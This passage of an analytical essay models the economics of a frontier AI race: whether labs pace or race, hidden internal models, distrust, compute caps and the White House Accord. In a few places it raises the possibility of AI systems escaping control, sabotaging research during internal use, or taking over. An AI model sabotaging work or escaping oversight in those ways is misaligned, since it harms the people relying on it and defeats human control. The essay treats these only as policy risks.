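The result depends on whether the danger comes from each month spent above the threshold or from each new step in capability. If it comes from each step, the hazard per unit of progress stays at 0.9 when everything speeds up, so the example stays in the middle region and equal acceleration does not harm the prospects for pacing. Danger per month fits a system that criminals could misuse for as long as it is available, while danger per step fits a system that might escape human control as soon as it is trained.

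Gan's model of a single lab split the risk evenly between the two. With an even split here, the hazard per unit of progress would fall only to 0.675, and pacing would still be possible after both speeds doubled. So I would treat the move to racing as a warning about one kind of danger, not as a general result.

A limit on top speed would also narrow the difference. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In the example, if safety advances at 1 and a law caps capability growth at 1.4, pacing is the only equilibrium.

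### Models that rivals can't see

In the analysis so far, each firm can see its rival's progress as it happens. In practice, companies use new AI models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, and assume that the rival learns of the model only when it is deployed.

During the lag, a firm that secretly races gains a lead of 1 − g per unit of time over a rival that is still pacing. The rival then finds out and races too, but it can't close the gap. Pacing survives only if the lag is short enough that this lead isn't worth the danger. By their formula, the longest lag that allows pacing in the constant-hazard example is:

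| Speed of safety (g) | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.55 or more | Any |

Secrecy does much less harm when safety advances faster. If safety advances slowly, even a brief lag in detecting a secret racer ends restraint, because the racer pulls ahead quickly. If g is at least 0.55, the danger deters a firm from racing even if its rival would never find out. The test here is whether restraint is a Nash equilibrium starting from a tie, which is weaker than the earlier test. Racing also passes this test at every lag, since a firm can't reduce the danger by slowing down while an equally advanced rival keeps racing.

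Independent evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag by reporting on AI systems before release. Amodei made this the first step of his plan in September, and by November he had reported that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. They may be more useful than the model implies, because it assumes that a hidden system is harmless until it is deployed. A system might sabotage research or escape while the company is still using it internally.

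### Rivals who might never stop

A firm that can see what its rival does may still not trust it. *Racing to Ruin*, a July paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models a race in which each firm can suspect that its rival is "crazy" and will never stop, however dangerous the race becomes. Each step forward creates danger, which ends once both firms have stopped for good. A firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay.

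If a firm thinks its rival is very likely to be crazy, stopping mostly means falling behind while the danger continues, so neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. With somewhat more trust, ordinary firms can both stop at an agreed moment, but they might also race forever. With still more trust, a firm that thinks its rival might otherwise keep racing gains by stopping first, because an ordinary rival will stop too once it finds out. The chance that two ordinary firms never stop then has an upper limit, and doubling the odds that a rival is ordinary cuts that limit to a quarter of its value.

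Faster monitoring can make things worse when trust is low. In one example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is ordinary. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the two firms can still agree to stop together. If the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3, each firm does better by racing until it has confirmation that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If the delay is below about 0.56, a firm does better by stopping first.

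This takes extreme distrust, at least in the example. If the firms see more than about a 12% chance that the rival is ordinary, faster monitoring only helps. But the example shows why inspectors may not be enough between rivals who each expect the other to cheat. Even if safety research reduces what a firm loses by stopping, it doesn't show the firm that its rival will also stop.

### Who pays for the threshold

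Both papers model only two firms. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each firm can watch its single rival and punish it for racing. With five firms, one that refused to slow down could push the frontier above the threshold alone, and the other four would face the danger whether or not they slowed down. In the evolutionary and static models, adding developers mostly increased the danger. It would probably make voluntary pacing harder too, although Fudenberg and Koh don't test this.

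The firms also count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. If they cared about harm to everyone else, they would pace in more situations. A government that cared about that harm might want them to pace even when racing is their only equilibrium.

The model's most important assumption about cheap safety labor is that neither firm pays for safety research. The threshold rises at speed g whatever the firms do, as if a university were doing all the research and giving it away. In reality, AI companies do much of it themselves, with chips they could use for capability research. A higher threshold protects both firms, so each has a reason to leave the research to the other. If both do, g falls and pacing becomes harder to sustain. Cheap labor makes it easier for one firm to do enough research alone, but a firm that expects its rival to race may still prefer to use its chips to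 race.

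## How much of a safety gain survives in a calibrated race

Better safety research could make the race less deadly even if rivals never slow down. The size of the benefit depends on how much of the improvement they use to go faster. The economist Li Gan estimated this effect in November 2026 in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The paper takes the model of a single lab from Gan's work on allocating computing power and applies it to three labs racing from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top experts.

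### Three developers and a prize

Gan fixes the safety share of each developer's computing power at 5%, so a developer chooses only the share for capability research. It makes this choice once, and the rest of its computing power goes to serving customers.

Safety knowledge, S, grows each month by the safety yield, which is 0.086 in the baseline. The hazard is e^(−S) times what it would be without that knowledge. After a year S is about 1.03, so a system of a given capability is 36% as dangerous as it would have been at the start. A slower developer knows more by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months running dangerous systems.

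A disaster at any of the three developers ruins them all. If there is no disaster, each developer ends up with a business worth 1, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3. Arriving first makes a developer more likely to win the prize but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of head start raises a developer's odds of winning the prize over a given rival by about 8%, so a developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of the prize. A lead therefore matters much less than in the short race in the evolutionary model, where the faster developer always won.

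### Which numbers are assumptions

Four of the main numbers come from the AI Futures Project scenario also used in the single-lab model: the 18 months at full speed, the 75% chance of disaster, the 40% chance if the government capped each company's risk, and, new in this model, the three companies. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives these numbers "for the sake of example".

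Gan also keeps the 50% share for capability research, which is a guess about how companies divide their chips, and assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the rise in capability. At full speed, that half takes only the last three months. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) allocates 64% of a company's computing budget to capability research in its example, with 19% for customers and 4% for research that doesn't advance capabilities.

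Gan again sets the safety yield to match the 40% figure. This model adds the value of a head start, which Gan sets so that racing developers would choose a share of 50%.

The 18-month race with a 75% chance of disaster is an input to the model. The model's results are the changes that follow when developers coordinate or safety research improves. The safety yield is based on a forecast of what regulation could achieve, not on a measurement of actual research.

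### The price of one more month

Suppose the three developers are level and one of them considers arriving a month later. If there is no disaster, its expected payoff is 2, with 1 coming from its business and 1 from a one-third chance of winning the prize, which is worth 3. The delay lowers its chance of the prize from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which reduces its expected payoff by about 2.5%. Receiving the payoff a month later reduces its value by another 0.25%.

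In return, slowing down makes a disaster less likely, but it reduces only the danger from the developer's own systems, which is a third of the total. So for a month's delay to make up for a loss of 2.75%, the same delay across the whole industry would have to be worth three times as much, or about 8.3%.

That 8.3% refers to cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the whole race, which is 1.39 when the chance of disaster is 75%. If a month is worth 8.3%, an extra month for everyone would lower this total by 0.083 and raise the chance of avoiding disaster from 25% to about 27%.

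Under a common rule, all three developers arrive a month later and nobody loses ground. The industry also counts all of the danger. The only cost is the 0.25% from waiting for the money, so delay is worthwhile as long as each month lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. Racing developers turn down every month of delay worth between 0.25% and 8.3%, and there are a lot of those:

| | Capability research | Length of the race | Chance of disaster |
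|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The lottery case shows that the prize matters a great deal, but it is only part of the explanation. If developers still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger from its own research, they would spend 3.1% on capability research, and the chance of disaster would be 33%. Ignoring two thirds of the danger makes every reason to hurry, including the prize, three times as strong.

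The 69-month race is an extreme case. A developer that devotes 0.06% of its chips to capability research makes meaningful progress only because its stock of chips keeps doubling for almost six years, by which time 0.06% is more than its entire original stock. No group of American companies could move that slowly with a foreign rival behind them. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted, so the last row is a better guide to what a domestic rule could do.

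### Better safety research, faster racing

Gan then raises the safety yield and lets the developers choose their speed again:

| Safety yield, relative to the baseline | Capability research in the race | Chance of disaster if they stayed at 50% | Chance of disaster in the race | Share of the gain given back | Chance of disaster under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 75% | | 5.8% |
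| 1.25 | 61% | 63% | 66% | 26% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 51% | 59% | 34% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 95% | 32% | 44% | 29% | 3.5% |

Developers speed up because better safety research has already removed more of the danger, so another month would remove less. That month is then worth less than 8.3%, and developers go faster until a month is worth 8.3% again or they run out of chips. When the research yields twice as much, they reach the limit, with 95% of their chips going to speed, 5% to safety and none to customers.

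Between two thirds and three quarters of the safety gain survives in the calibrated race, whereas risk compensation cancelled all of it in the simple contest between two developers. One reason is that extra chips add little speed in this model. Using 95% of chips for speed instead of 50% shortens the race only from 18 months to 14.6.

A tenfold fall in the cost of safety labor raises the yield by less than tenfold. In the model, only half of safety learning depends on safety's share of computing power, and that half grows with the square root of that share. If cheaper labor has the same effect as ten times as much safety computing, the yield rises by a factor of 0.5 + 0.5 × √10, or about 2.1. That is close to the bottom row of the table, where the chance of disaster is still 44%.

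The improvement also has to be real. Developers who wrongly believed that their automated researchers had doubled the yield would spend 95% on capability research and face an 81% chance of disaster, up from 75%. If the yield actually fell to three quarters of the baseline, perhaps because the research had become less reliable, they would again spend 95% because they would gain so little by waiting, and the chance of disaster would be 89%.

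A separate experiment raises the share of chips that every developer must spend on safety. The chance of disaster in the race is 67.5% when that share is 10%, and 53.6% when it is 25%. At 25%, developers put all their remaining chips into capability research. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the chance of disaster is 4.1%. Giving safety research five times as many chips speeds up learning by only about 60%, so a moderate improvement in how well safety researchers use their chips could speed it up as much.

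### Adding a speed limit

An unrestricted race with double the yield (44%) is slightly safer than a common rule that can delay the race by only a year (47%). A developer or government choosing between them has no strong reason to prefer the rule.

The two work much better together. Larsen and Dean propose that companies publish audited accounts of their computing power and spend no more than a set share on capability research. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think probably isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover. Gan doesn't study this cap, but putting it into the model's equations gives the following:

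| | Baseline safety yield | Double the yield |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 75% | 44% |
| 15% cap on capability research | 58% | 14% |

With a cap, developers can't use the safety gain to go faster. The race also takes about 25 months, which gives the better research more time to accumulate. Lifland and colleagues suggest stricter limits that would reserve at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. Under those limits, the same equations give a race of 33 months and a chance of disaster of about 12%, even if safety researchers are no more productive than in the baseline. But Lifland and colleagues expect some of the safety work to advance capabilities too, which would make the real chance of disaster higher.

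### One developer holding back

A developer that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. Suppose one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the share that the rule would set. Its rivals are still competing with each other for the prize, so they cut their shares only from 50% to 35%. The chance of disaster falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the one from applying the rule to everyone. If the careful developer cuts its share only to 10%, its rivals barely respond, and the chance of disaster is 68%.

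Doubling the safety yield for all three developers therefore does more for safety than a near-total stop by one of them. Amodei has proposed a legal speed limit on AI self-improvement, and Anthropic is already running a 14-day version of it, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. In a race like Gan's, such restraint would do more good if it helped bring about a rule for everyone, or if the company used the time for safety research that it shared with its rivals.

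Without enforcement, the three developers wouldn't keep a promise to adopt the slow pace. At that pace an extra month is worth only 0.25%, and a developer competing for the prize needs it to be worth 8.3%, so each would speed up again. Developers could instead publish every capability finding immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and more research would only bring forward a danger they all share. In the model, they would choose the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, companies would delay publication or keep some work private, and rivals abroad could read whatever was published.

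### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The signatories agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are.
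2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The text leaves open turning the accord's steps into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering this.

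In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each developer gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Making the four layers compulsory wouldn't change this unless the law also limited speed. Audits could still lead companies to do more or better safety research, which might lower the chance of disaster. In the earlier experiments, that chance fell to 53.6% when every company used a quarter of its chips for safety, and to 44% when safety research was instead twice as productive.

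The model may underrate audits, because an auditor who found a serious problem could persuade a company to delay or withdraw a system. That would slow the company down when delay is most useful. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so outsiders may never know whether anyone acted on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. If they used those meetings to agree on the speed of research, they might face problems under competition law. Gan thinks regulators should distinguish such agreements, and agreements about safety, from agreements about prices or output, but should not assume that an exemption would be harmless.

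### If the race is less dangerous, or shorter

Many people would consider a 75% chance of disaster far too high, so Gan also sets the chance at 25%. A racing developer then accepts an extra month only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.017. That is about seven times what a common rule requires, compared with 33 times in the 75% case. The common rule lowers the chance of disaster to 3.8%.

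Gan doesn't repeat the yield experiment for this case, but the equations imply that developers would choose the same shares for capability research as before. An extra month removes less danger, but developers also demand proportionally less in return for waiting. Doubling the yield lowers the chance of disaster from 25% to about 11%, and developers give up about a fifth of the safety gain. This is somewhat better for the hopeful view of automated labor, partly because the race comes closer to what a common rule would achieve. The model no longer fits if the chance of disaster is below about 12%, because developers would then devote more than 50% to capability research even without a prize.

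Shorter races are worse for the hopeful view. If a full-speed race lasts 9 months and a head start is worth as much as before, developers put 95% of their effort into capability research and finish in 7 months, with a 77% chance of disaster. The same danger is spread over fewer months, so each month is more dangerous and developers gain more by finishing sooner.

Developers already at the limit can't respond to better safety research by speeding up further. But safety knowledge builds month by month, and a 7-month race leaves little time for that. If developers stay at 95%, doubling the yield lowers the chance of disaster only to about 58%, compared with 44% in the longer race. The hopeful view therefore depends on capability research not speeding up too much.

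### What developers can't do in the model

Developers in the model can't cut their safety work when it becomes more productive, but a real company whose researchers had become twice as useful might decide it needed fewer of them. If a developer in the model doubled its yield and then stopped all dedicated safety research, it would lose half of its learning and return to its original rate. Any chips it moved to capability research would make the race more dangerous than before. The share of the gain that survives could therefore be much smaller than two thirds.

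The model also leaves out income from customers, which probably makes its developers too willing to race. Few companies could use 95% of their chips for capability research and serve no customers for more than a year. If they needed the revenue and kept capability research at 50% of their chips, doubling the yield would lower the chance of disaster to 32% instead of 44%.

The model also simplifies by making safety learning depend on the share of chips that goes to safety, not the number of chips. Each developer's stock of chips grows eightfold during an 18-month race, but 5% of the larger stock adds no more knowledge per month than 5% of the smaller one. That seems too pessimistic if AI systems running on those chips do most of the research.

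If the half of learning that needs chips grew with the square root of the number of chips, safety knowledge would build up nearly 40% faster over the race. Most of the improvement would come in the later months, when the danger is greatest. Developers might then have more reason to wait, since each extra month would add more knowledge.

### Yields far above double

The hopeful view looks strongest if safety research becomes many times more productive. Gan's experiments stop at double the yield, where developers are already at the 95% limit. Beyond that yield, they can't put any more chips into speed, so any further improvement reduces the danger. The same happens in the safety-performance tradeoff model, where developers stop offsetting safety gains once they reach the performance boundary.

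With five times the baseline yield, the equations put the chance of disaster at about 4%, lower than under the common rule with the baseline yield. With ten times, the chance is about 1%. A race would then be fairly safe even if nobody agreed to slow down.

But those yields are hard to reach. If cheap labor works like extra safety computing, a fivefold yield takes 81 times as much of it, and a tenfold yield 361 times as much. If 30% of safety work is waiting, as in the earlier example, no amount of labor can raise the yield more than 3.3 times, and even at that limit the chance of disaster is about 15%. The calculation also assumes that each additional unit of knowledge removes the same proportion of the remaining danger. But if some failures stay hidden from every test, the danger will stop falling at some point.

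The same AI labor would probably speed up capability research too. If each developer's chips became twice as productive at capability research, the race could end in under nine months. The chance of disaster would then be about 18% instead of 4% with five times the safety yield, and about 3% instead of 1% with ten times the yield.
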